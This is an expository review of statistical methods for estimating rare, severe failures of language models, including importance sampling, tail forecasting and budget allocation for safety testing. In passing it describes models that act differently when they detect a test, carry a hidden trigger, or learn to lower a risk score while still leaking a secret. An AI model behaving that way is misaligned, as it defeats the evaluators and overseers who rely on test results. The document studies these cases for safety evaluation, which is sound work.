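Small changes in wording also greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer, so a precise estimate for one wording can be almost useless for another. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

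### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it still misses anything much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling gets more out of each answer. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails often, then corrects for the alteration:

P(harm) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, p(x) is the probability that the real model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

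Suppose the real model gives one particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the altered model gives it half the time. Out of 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 500 are harmful. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, so they add up to about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives about 1 in 10,000, the correct rate. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 answers from the real model would probably include no failures.

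A model can fail in many ways, and the estimate is reliable only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the real one. If the altered model never gives a kind of harmful answer that the real model occasionally gives, the estimate leaves that kind out. If it gives that kind too rarely, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. Altering the model more strongly makes failures more common but less like the real ones, so Angell and colleagues look for a compromise.

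They report that their estimates matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. But the ordinary sampling results were themselves imprecise. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers contains about ten harmful ones, and the 95% range runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. The comparison also excluded any request for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer. Some of their estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, are too low for ordinary sampling to check.

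Reichherzer and colleagues take a related approach to failures that training has made rare. They exaggerate the difference between the model before and after that training, in the unsafe direction, until failures are common. They measure the exaggerated model's failure rate and how fast it is changing, then extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to the real model to estimate its failure rate. In one example, a model has to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through the code's running time. Two thousand runs of the real model typically contain no failures, whereas 124 of 1,024 runs of the exaggerated version failed.

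Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counting. The method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled runs, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. Importance sampling on the same runs was more accurate than the straight-line estimate when a failure could take only one form, but the straight-line estimate avoided importance sampling's largest errors when failures took several forms and the exaggerated version did not always reproduce them.

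Both research teams needed access to the model's internals or its token probabilities, which a developer has but an outside tester of a closed model usually doesn't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the model's answers. It estimates a small probability as the product of larger ones. A tester might keep the tenth of prompts that produce the worst answers, generate variations on them, keep the worst tenth again, and repeat. Three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

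Eshra and colleagues estimated tail probabilities for 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. For those two models, the failure was only that answers were too long. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method also requires a scale, such as length, on which near misses score higher than ordinary answers, and a flat refusal doesn't show how close the model came to complying.

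*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) raises the more basic objection that making severe failures common enough to count may be dangerous even during a test. The danger is presumably greater for an agent with access to real systems than for a chatbot whose harmful answers nobody acts on.

### Forecasting the worst query

A tester can also extrapolate from near misses. Hydrologists use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to language models.

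Their starting point is that each query has its own probability, p, of producing the failure, even if no failure has occurred yet. They estimate p for every test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the highest scores, the theory suggests a straight-line relationship:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. On this line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

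Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1-in-1,000 chance. If p is the chance of failure, −ln p has halved between these two thresholds, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a 3% chance of producing the failure, and the worst of 100,000 an 18% chance. A tester who recorded one answer to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

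Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From at most 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among up to 90,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. Most of these involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

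To save computing, most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can express the same information in many ways. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they divided the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could be in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a new kind of request.

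Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. If a developer could extrapolate that far from a million test queries, the forecast would cover a billion queries, about a day's traffic for a popular model. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

Even under that assumption, the forecast can fail badly. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to toxic prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and tried to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case they chose to illustrate a large error, the actual probability was about 60 times the forecast.

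Their explanation is that a small test can miss a whole kind of input. In one of their experiments, a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are optimized attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. If those prompts carry little information about the attacks, no forecasting method can recover the missing information from them. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were not so consistently low, which may be because they generated their queries by giving a model standard instructions, and such queries are less varied than those of real users.

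Schwarzer and Niekum address this by retraining the model so that its worst cases fall closer to the line. Retraining reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and 14 in a simulated maze with traps. The method needs examples of the rare inputs during training, so it doesn't help with attacks that nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also caution that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

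### When no search finds the trigger

Importance sampling over inputs works only if the tester can find some input that causes the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses a broader problem called low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model produces a particular output on a given distribution of inputs, both precisely specified, when the output is too rare to appear in a random sample.

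"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on very small language models of one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target. Running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs first established the true probabilities. Each method then had only 65,536 runs to estimate the probability of targets that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would usually return an estimate of zero.

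Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Here it meant searching for inputs that push the model towards the target. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that produces the target. It records the model's internal states on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target. Their best version splits each state into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,536 real states yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

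Activation extrapolation was less accurate, but Wu and Hilton think it is worth pursuing because some triggers may be impossible to find. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work out which input gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random. Similarly, if a model misbehaved only when it received a secret signal, a search could fail to find that signal.

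Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling on these models often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets. A budget based on such an estimate would give the failure no money. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the target in stages, like Eshra and colleagues', but works on internal states. It had less bias but more scatter across targets.

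To rank such methods, one has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and can be adjusted to penalize underestimates more or less heavily. When errors in both directions counted about equally, their method beat all the others on two of the three models and tied for best on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation did best because it tended to overestimate.

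Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer estimates that err high. That makes sense when deciding whether to release a model, but it can leave more expected harm when a developer is dividing a fixed budget. If the developer in the three-failure example underestimates C's expected harm tenfold, C gets nothing and $14.5 million of expected harm remains. If the developer overestimates it tenfold, C gets $5.1 million, A and B get less than $500,000 each, and $16.6 million remains. The overestimate is worse here because it leaves two failures almost unprotected instead of one.

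### Failures that sampling cannot reach

All of these methods need a definition of failure, the h(x) in the importance sampling formula. They produce no estimate for a failure that nobody has thought to define.

Even a failure that people can describe may be hard for a program to recognize. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. To estimate how often the assistant would suggest one, a tester needs a program that recognizes such suggestions. The Center says it doesn't know how to build one that would catch most catastrophes without also ruling out any useful assistant. A program can check whether a refund was correct or a line of code is insecure, but not whether a complicated plan would cause a disaster months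 later. Human experts could judge some plans, but reviewing three million at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person.

The rule of three also depends on tests resembling real use. People who want to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses, and ordinary people use models in settings nobody tested. Even a test set that looks realistic may not be enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still have extremes that differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough.

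A model that can tell when people are testing it poses a harder problem. If it misbehaves only when it is confident that the situation is real, a clean test record can show that it rarely misbehaves in tests but not that it rarely misbehaves in real use, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to detect such a model through its mistakes. Even a model that is very good at recognizing tests will probably mistake one for real use occasionally. These mistakes might be far too rare for sampling to catch, but a method that analyzed the model's internal structure could in principle show that they were more likely than in a harmless model. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs broad enough to include any situation the model might encounter. The definition of catastrophe would then have to be so strict that a model could not satisfy it by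 accident.

Such an estimate would depend heavily on its assumptions, as an example from the Center shows. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all extreme at once, and each is extreme 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 10^−40. But a model that was deliberately planning a catastrophe might activate all 20 together, and the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. The method would have to detect that connection without any examples of the catastrophe. At the time of the essay, it had not outperformed importance sampling in the Center's experiments.

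### From small models to leading ones

The rule of three and the importance sampling formula hold for a model of any size, but measured failure rates vary widely between models. Among Angell and colleagues' five small models, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is no basis for predicting the figure for a leading model. The finding that repeated sampling can reveal failures that a single answer misses is more likely to apply to leading models, because they also produce their answers partly at random.

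There is less evidence about whether the estimation methods still work on larger models. Wu and Hilton studied only models of at most four layers and outputs of a single token, as did Parulekar and Liu, who say their method does not certify safety. Reichherzer and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as 1 in 100,000 on a model with 8 billion parameters. Forecasting from near misses has the best record on larger models, because Jones and colleagues used it on Claude models that Anthropic was then selling. The underestimates that Schwarzer and Niekum found showed no trend with size between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. This gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger models, though Schwarzer and Niekum did not test any at the frontier.

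Leading models also increasingly work as agents that take many steps and use outside tools, whereas Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They explain how to extend importance sampling to longer interactions by multiplying the ratios p/q from every step, but small differences between p and q then accumulate. If the ratio at each of 1,000 tokens typically differed from 1 by 10% in a random direction, the run's weight would typically be off by a factor of more than 20.

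Direct counting gets harder too, because each test of an agent takes longer and costs more. At $100 a run, the developer's entire $6 million would buy 60,000 runs. Even if the agent failed in none of them, it could still be failing once in every 20,000 tasks.

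## Which failures does a limited testing budget reach?

A developer with a budget of 60,000 agent runs still has to decide which situations to test and how many runs to give each. Testing every situation equally is simple, but it uses as many runs on harmless situations as on dangerous ones. Newer methods use early results to decide where to test next. They find many more failures with the same number of runs, but mostly failures common enough to show up early.

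### Testing where failures look worst

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tried one such method, described in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, on an AI agent that handles airline customer service. They used 70 scenarios, such as cancelling a booking or changing a flight. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and a second copy of GPT-4o played the customer. The agent went through each scenario 6 to 17 times, for a total of 824 recorded trials.

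Every scenario has a fixed impact score that measures how much a failure would matter. A scenario scores 5 if it involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and needs a payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change, and 1 if the agent only looks something up.

The method estimates each scenario's failure probability. It starts from a flat prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updates the estimate after each trial. It picks the next trial by Thompson sampling, drawing a random plausible probability for each scenario, multiplying it by the impact score, and running the scenario with the highest product. A scenario with few trials has a wide range of plausible probabilities, so the draw is sometimes high and the scenario gets another trial. The full version also predicts failures from features of the scenario, such as whether it involves a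 payment, which helps most when a scenario has no trials of its own.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared methods by replaying the recorded trials. With a budget of 50 trials, their method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester who knew every result in advance could have found. Uniform testing found 25%. A rule much simpler than theirs, which usually picks the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, found 82%. With 700 trials, their method found 99.7% and uniform testing found 81%.

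The score counts every failed trial, so a scenario that fails ten times counts ten times. About 43 of the method's 50 trials failed, nearly all in scenarios with an impact of 5, and all of these failures could have come from just three scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. The failures were also common, since the agent failed in about 43% of trials under uniform testing.

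### Scenarios that have not failed yet

The agent never failed in 24 of the 70 scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury call these scenarios trivial and count it as an advantage that their method used only 2.8% of its 50 trials on them, compared with 34% for uniform testing.

But 6 to 17 clean trials are weak evidence. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 39% after 6 clean trials and 16% after 17. A scenario with a true failure rate of 1% has an 89% chance of passing 12 trials in a row. The replay also contains no failures for these scenarios, so every trial spent on them counts as wasted, and no method could have scored better by testing them longer.

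Such a method can soon shift testing away from a severe scenario that has not failed. Suppose a scenario with an impact of 5 has had n clean trials and no failures, and a scenario with an impact of 1 is known to fail 30% of the time. With a flat prior, the average estimate of the first scenario's failure probability is 1/(n + 2), so its priority is 5/(n + 2). The second scenario's priority is 0.3. After 15 clean trials, the more serious scenario has the lower priority.

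Thompson sampling would keep testing the serious scenario for a while, because it draws plausible values at random instead of comparing averages. After 15 trials without a failure, it would still choose that scenario 37% of the time. After 100, it would choose it about one time in 500. By then, a failure with a 1-in-1,000 chance per trial would have had only a 10% chance of appearing.

Predictions from features can extend the search. If they put the serious scenario's failure rate at 50%, its average priority falls behind after 30 clean trials instead of 15. But the predictions are based on failures that have already occurred, so they help only if the rare failure resembles the common ones. The impact scale adds to the problem because it counts a catastrophe as at most five times as bad as a failed lookup, while one occurrence of C does 100 million times as much harm as one occurrence of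 A.

### Failures hidden by shallow sampling

Angell and colleagues found that safety tests miss many failures when they record only one answer to each prompt. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how many failures remain hidden after five answers. They gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. They collected five answers to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run.

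| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts seen to fail, 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts seen to fail, 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |

The overall rate of unsafe answers barely changed, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Five answers per prompt gives 28,470 answers, which is plenty for estimating the overall rate, but five is too few to show which prompts can produce an unsafe answer.

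Generating 150 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Broadwater and Broadwater looked for a way to choose which prompts to test further. They trained a statistical model on the five-answer results to predict each prompt's risk from its wording and meaning, then ranked the prompts that had looked clean. For Qwen, 790 of the 4,923 prompts that had looked clean failed in the longer run. The riskiest tenth by the ranking contained 25.4% of these hidden failures, about two and a half times as many as a random tenth would. For Gemma, the riskiest tenth contained 18.7% of the hidden failures.

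A simpler method, which ranks clean-looking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen. It found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice, which suggests that much of the gain comes from searching near known failures. A failure unlike any common one would rank low, and about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth of the ranking.

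Some of the hidden failures are probably false alarms, since the AI model's verdicts on the answers matched a human reviewer's in only 80% of a sample of 200. Even in the longer run, 150 answers without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of about 2%. Broadwater and Broadwater say their method helps find failures but does not certify safety.

### Finding failures and estimating harm

A developer may test to find failures to fix, or to estimate the total harm that goes into the budget. A scenario that fails every time is valuable for finding failures, but after a few trials, running it again adds almost nothing to the harm estimate.

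Results from a search for failures also overstate how often the system fails overall. The agent failed in about 87% of the 50 trials chosen by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's method, which targets likely failures, but its failure rate across all the scenarios was about half that. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recommend separate budgets for finding failures and for estimating reliability.

For estimating a total, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the standard answer in 1934. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply it to the testing of AI models. Suppose that failure i has severity sᵢ and probability pᵢ each time someone uses the system, and that each failure needs its own tests. The expected harm per use is the sum of sᵢ × pᵢ. If the developer runs nᵢ tests for failure i and uses the observed failure rate as the estimate of pᵢ, the variance of the estimated total is

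Variance = Σ sᵢ² × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ

One more test for failure i lowers the variance by about sᵢ² × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ². The best split makes this reduction the same for every failure, for the same reason that the best budget equalizes marginal returns. Taking square roots gives Neyman allocation:

nᵢ is proportional to sᵢ × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Morikawa and colleagues show that a tester who adds tests one at a time, each where it lowers the variance most, reaches the best allocation of the full budget. So a tester who knows the probabilities avoids the problem that lumpy safeguards create for a planner who considers only the next dollar.

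If two failures have the same expected harm, Neyman allocation always gives more tests to the rarer one, because its harm is harder to estimate. For example, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance has the same expected harm as one with a one-in-a-hundred chance if it is 10,000 times as severe. The rare failure has a weight of 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, and the common one has a weight of 1 × 0.0995, or about 0.1, so the rare failure gets about 100 times as many tests.

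Tests for severe failures may also cost more, for example because experts have to judge the answers. Morikawa and colleagues note that the number of tests should then fall with the square root of the cost per test. If each test for the rare failure costs 100 times as much as one for the common failure, the rare failure gets 10 times as many tests instead of 100 times as many, but 1,000 times as much money.

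In the three-failure example, suppose the system handles 100 million requests a year and the chance of each failure is spread evenly over them. C then has a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring on each request. Neyman allocation assigns 97% of the tests to C, 3% to B and about 0.01% to A. But with three million tests, the developer would have about a 3-in-a-million chance of seeing C even once. The estimate of yearly harm would have a standard deviation of about $6 billion, while the true figure is $30 million. No other split of the three million tests would give a more precise estimate by direct counting.

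### When a pilot finds nothing

Neyman allocation uses the failure probabilities, which the tests are meant to estimate. A common solution is to run a small pilot first and use its results in the formula. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a theory of AI capability, proposes this procedure for measuring how well language models answer questions.

The procedure can go badly wrong for rare failures. Suppose the pilot runs 1,000 tests each for the one-in-a-million failure and the one-in-a-hundred failure. The rare failure has a 99.9% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, its observed rate is zero, so its weight is 10,000 × √0 = 0 and it gets no further tests. The developer then spends the rest of the budget on the common failure and estimates the total harm at about half its true value. The reported margin of error also leaves out the rare failure, so the estimate looks precise.

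Morikawa and colleagues show that allocating tests based on a small pilot can give less accurate results than dividing them equally, even when failures are fairly common. In a simulated test with five groups of inputs, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%, the two-step procedure had a mean squared error between 4 and 38 times that of the ideal allocation. Equal division never had more than 1.5 times the ideal's error. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a similar finding by Cai and Rafi (2024), that a small pilot can make the calculated allocation less efficient than an equal one.

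Morikawa and colleagues' own method, like Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's, draws random plausible values instead of plugging in the pilot's result. Here the values represent how much the results in each group vary, so a group with no observed failures can still get more tests. In the simulated test, the method's error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. That is good evidence that the method works for error rates of 2% or more, but not for rates of one in a million.

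When failures are rarer and a pilot finds none, the allocation depends almost entirely on the tester's assumptions. A tester who starts from a flat prior would estimate the rare failure's probability at about 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean tests, which is a thousand times too high. A tester could instead avoid estimating probabilities. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if the aim is to limit the error without knowing how much results vary within each group, the best number of tests for a group is proportional to its weight alone. When the total is a sum of harms, the weight is the severity.

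| Basis for the allocation | Tests of the rare failure for each test of the common one |
|---|---|
| True probabilities | 100 |
| Observed rates, clean pilot | 0 |
| Flat prior and clean pilot | About 3,000 |
| Severity alone | 10,000 |

Only someone who already knows the probabilities can work out the ideal figure of 100. Using the observed rates means giving up on the rare failure, while the other two methods give it far more of the budget than the ideal, which leaves less for the common failure.

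Morikawa and colleagues warn that aiming for a precise average can leave too few tests for groups that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum number of tests for every group. A minimum ensures that testers keep checking for a failure, but a few thousand tests would still be unlikely to reveal a one-in-a-million failure. It also covers only the failures on the tester's list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system might fail.

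### What a test is worth

Even a precise estimate has no value unless it leads to a better decision. Suppose a model may have a flaw that would cause $50 million of expected harm, and an $8 million safeguard would prevent all of it. The safeguard is worth buying if the flaw is more than 16% likely, because 16% of $50 million is $8 million. If the flaw exists, each test has a 1% chance of revealing it, and a single failed test proves that it exists.

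A developer who thinks the flaw is 30% likely will buy the safeguard unless clean tests bring that probability below 16%, which takes 81 of them. A batch of 80 tests is therefore worthless, because the developer would buy the safeguard whatever the results.

| Number of tests | Value of the tests | Cost at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $0 | $0.8 million |
| 100 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
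| 300 | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |

This is the pattern behind Radner and Stiglitz's zero-value result. Whitmeyer explains that when there are only a few options, each is best over a range of beliefs. Information that leaves the decision-maker's belief within the same range does not change the decision. Here, a developer who looks only at the next test never starts testing, while one who considers the whole batch would run 300 tests.

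By contrast, a developer who thinks the flaw is only 10% likely would not buy the safeguard if it ran no tests. The first test has a 10% × 1% = 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw, and finding it would save $42 million, the $50 million of harm minus the cost of the safeguard. The first test is therefore worth $42,000, which is more than it costs.

The difference is that finding one failure can settle the question, which one clean test cannot do. In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2001) find that the zero-value result requires beliefs and choices to change gradually as information grows. One of their counterexamples involves a small chance of a conclusive signal, similar to the chance of finding the flaw here. In another, the decision-maker starts out undecided between two options, so even weak evidence can determine the choice.

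Rarity matters because it makes a failure harder to find by testing. If each test had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the flaw, instead of 1%, the first test would be worth $4.20. Later tests would be worth even less, so no number of tests would be worth their cost of $10,000 each. A developer could then have good reason not to test for a severe failure by ordinary sampling. The calculation would change if the tester could make the failure appear more often in tests, as importance sampling does.

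The value of information also affects how to divide tests between systems. Suppose a developer has 20 separate models, each with a 30% chance of such a flaw, and can run 1,500 tests. Giving each model 75 tests has no value because 75 tests are never enough to change a decision. Giving 300 tests to each of five randomly chosen models and buying the safeguard for the other 15 produces about $25 million of value. Whitmeyer's argument that information can have diminishing returns from the start relies on similar mixing, in which a decision-maker combines stronger and weaker tests instead of always using a weak one.

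### Setting test effort by consequence

Another approach, which Srivastava proposes in R-BED, is to set testing priorities before any results come in, so a pilot that finds no problems cannot lower the priority of a severe failure. An organization first judges how serious the possible consequences are and how many people or decisions they could affect, ignoring any safeguards. That judgment helps determine which claims about the system to test, how thoroughly to test them, and how independent the testers should be.

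Unlike an adaptive method, R-BED also bases the required number of tests on the highest acceptable failure rate, which the organization fixes in advance. The rule of three gives roughly how many tests without a failure that rate requires. If the organization can't run that many, it records the claim as unresolved under Srivastava's rules.

After release, R-BED sorts possible failures into four tiers that determine how often staff check for warning signs and retest safeguards. A failure with high or severe consequences goes in the top tier if its safeguards are unproven, if the evidence is out of date, or if staff might not notice the problem before it does harm. A severe or irreversible failure never falls below the second tier, even with proven safeguards. The suggested schedule for the top tier includes daily checks and monthly retests of safeguards.

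When there is too much work for the available staff, the organization funds the tiers in order. It reserves part of the budget for random audits, which may find problems that the ranking missed. It reports whatever it can't fund to a governance committee instead of quietly moving it to a lower tier.

In the three-failure example, C would be in the top tier unless the developer could show that its safeguards worked, however many tests had come back clean. A, the wrong refund of $1,000, would be in a lower tier and might get no money in a tight year, even though it causes as much expected harm as C. A failure's tier doesn't depend on how likely the failure is, so the colleague who adds a one-in-a-billion catastrophe to the list could get it into the top tier as easily as C. Enough such additions could use up the money for everything else. The tier also doesn't depend on whether a test is likely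 to find anything.

R-BED is an untested proposal. Srivastava's only worked example is an invented refund agent, and the suggested schedules are illustrations. Srivastava hypothesizes that R-BED's tiers would prevent more expected harm than monitoring by frequency or dividing effort equally. A study confirming this would not show that the tiers do better than a budget based on expected harm, because the hypothesis doesn't include that comparison.

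## How do estimates come to understate rare, severe harm?

Even a developer who counts every loss, including those that fall on other people, can underestimate a rare, severe failure so badly that they spend nothing on it. In the three-failure example, a tenfold underestimate left C with nothing, but an underestimate by a factor of about 4.5 is enough. Once A and B have received $3 million each, another dollar spent on either removes about $1.12 of expected harm. The first dollar spent on C appears to remove 50 cents for every $1 million of C's estimated expected harm. If that estimate is below $2.23 million, instead of the true $10 million, the first dollar spent on C appears to remove less harm than another dollar spent on A or B, so C gets nothing.

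| Developer's estimate of C's expected harm | Money for C | True expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $4.4 million | $14.5 million |
| $20 million | $2.9 million | $11.6 million |
| $10 million (correct) | $2.0 million | $11.0 million |
| $5 million | $1.1 million | $11.7 million |
| Below $2.23 million | $0 | $14.5 million |

Overestimating or underestimating C by a factor of two does little damage, but overestimating it sixfold does as much damage as leaving it out. The effect of an underestimate also depends on the budget. With $3 million to spend, C would get nothing if it were underestimated by a factor of slightly more than two, while with $12 million the factor would have to be about 20.

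### Short records

The simplest way to estimate a probability is to count past incidents. B has a 10% chance of happening each year, so a developer with five years of records has a 59% chance of never having seen it. A developer that relies only on such a record would estimate B's chance at zero and budget nothing for it. A developer that saw B once would put its yearly chance at 20%, twice the true figure. The estimates are correct on average across many developers, but most developers' estimates are too low.

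Sampling tests have the same weakness when failures are very rare, so they can't fill the gap for C. An AI system's record is also short because developers keep replacing their models, so ten years of incidents would mostly come from systems that nobody uses any more.

People can also misjudge severity when they rely on past records. Yudkowsky (2008) describes flood-plain managers who treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to plan for. A planner who did the same with AI incidents would leave out any more severe than those seen recently, and these can account for most of the expected harm.

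Small incidents might give some warning of large ones, but not if harm jumps suddenly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models a system that causes no harm until some quantity, such as the computing power it uses, crosses a threshold, after which losses can be enormous. A record from below the threshold would show no losses, however close the system had come to it. The model assumes such a threshold exists and is not evidence that any real AI system has one.

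### Medians and most likely cases

Calculating expected harm requires the mean probability and the mean loss. But people asked for a best guess often give a different figure, such as the median or the most likely value, which can be far below the mean for rare, severe failures.

Suppose five equally credible experts put C's yearly chance at 1, 10, 20, 70 and 400 in a million. The mean is about 100 in a million, or the 1 in 10,000 used in the example. The median is 20 in a million, which would put C's expected harm at $2 million, just low enough for C to lose all its funding.

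The mean also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the highest answer. Without the fifth expert, it would fall to about 25 in a million. Dropping that answer would be a serious mistake if the expert knows something the others don't, but keeping it could let one overconfident person quadruple the estimate. A planner has to look at the expert's reasons to decide, because the choice of formula can't settle the question.

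The same problem affects the size of the loss. Suppose the developer's uncertainty about C's loss follows a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the developer is 90% sure that the loss is within a factor of ten of the median. The mean is then 2.7 times the median and 19 times the most likely value. If the mean is $100 billion, the median is about $38 billion and the most likely loss is about $5 billion. A developer who budgeted for the most likely loss would give C nothing. If the 90% range extended to a factor of 17 or more either way, a developer who budgeted for the median would also give C nothing.

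### Scores from 1 to 5

Many organizations avoid numbers like these by scoring each risk for frequency and severity and looking up its priority in a grid called a risk matrix. Cox (2008) shows in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

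Both problems are easy to reproduce. Suppose an organization sets priorities by multiplying a failure's severity score by its frequency score. The severity score is 1 for harm below $10,000, 2 from $10,000, 3 from $1 million, 4 from $100 million and 5 from $10 billion. The frequency score is 1 for failures rarer than 1 in 1,000 a year, 2 from 1 in 1,000, 3 from 1 in 100, 4 from once a year and 5 from 100 times a year.

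| Failure | Frequency | Severity | Priority | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | $10 million |
| B | 3 | 4 | 12 | $10 million |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 | $10 million |
| 1-in-200 chance of losing $9 billion | 2 | 4 | 8 | $45 million |

B gets more than twice the priority of A or C, although all three have the same expected harm. B also ranks above the failure in the last row, which has 4.5 times B's expected harm.

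If the developer divided the $6 million among A, B and C in proportion to these priorities, C would get $1.4 million and $12.1 million of expected harm would remain, not much more than the lowest possible $11.0 million. This method does much worse when a failure's loss exceeds the top of the scale. If C's loss were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, its score would still be 5, so the developer would divide the money the same way. That would leave about $513 million of expected harm, whereas spending everything on C would leave $70 million.

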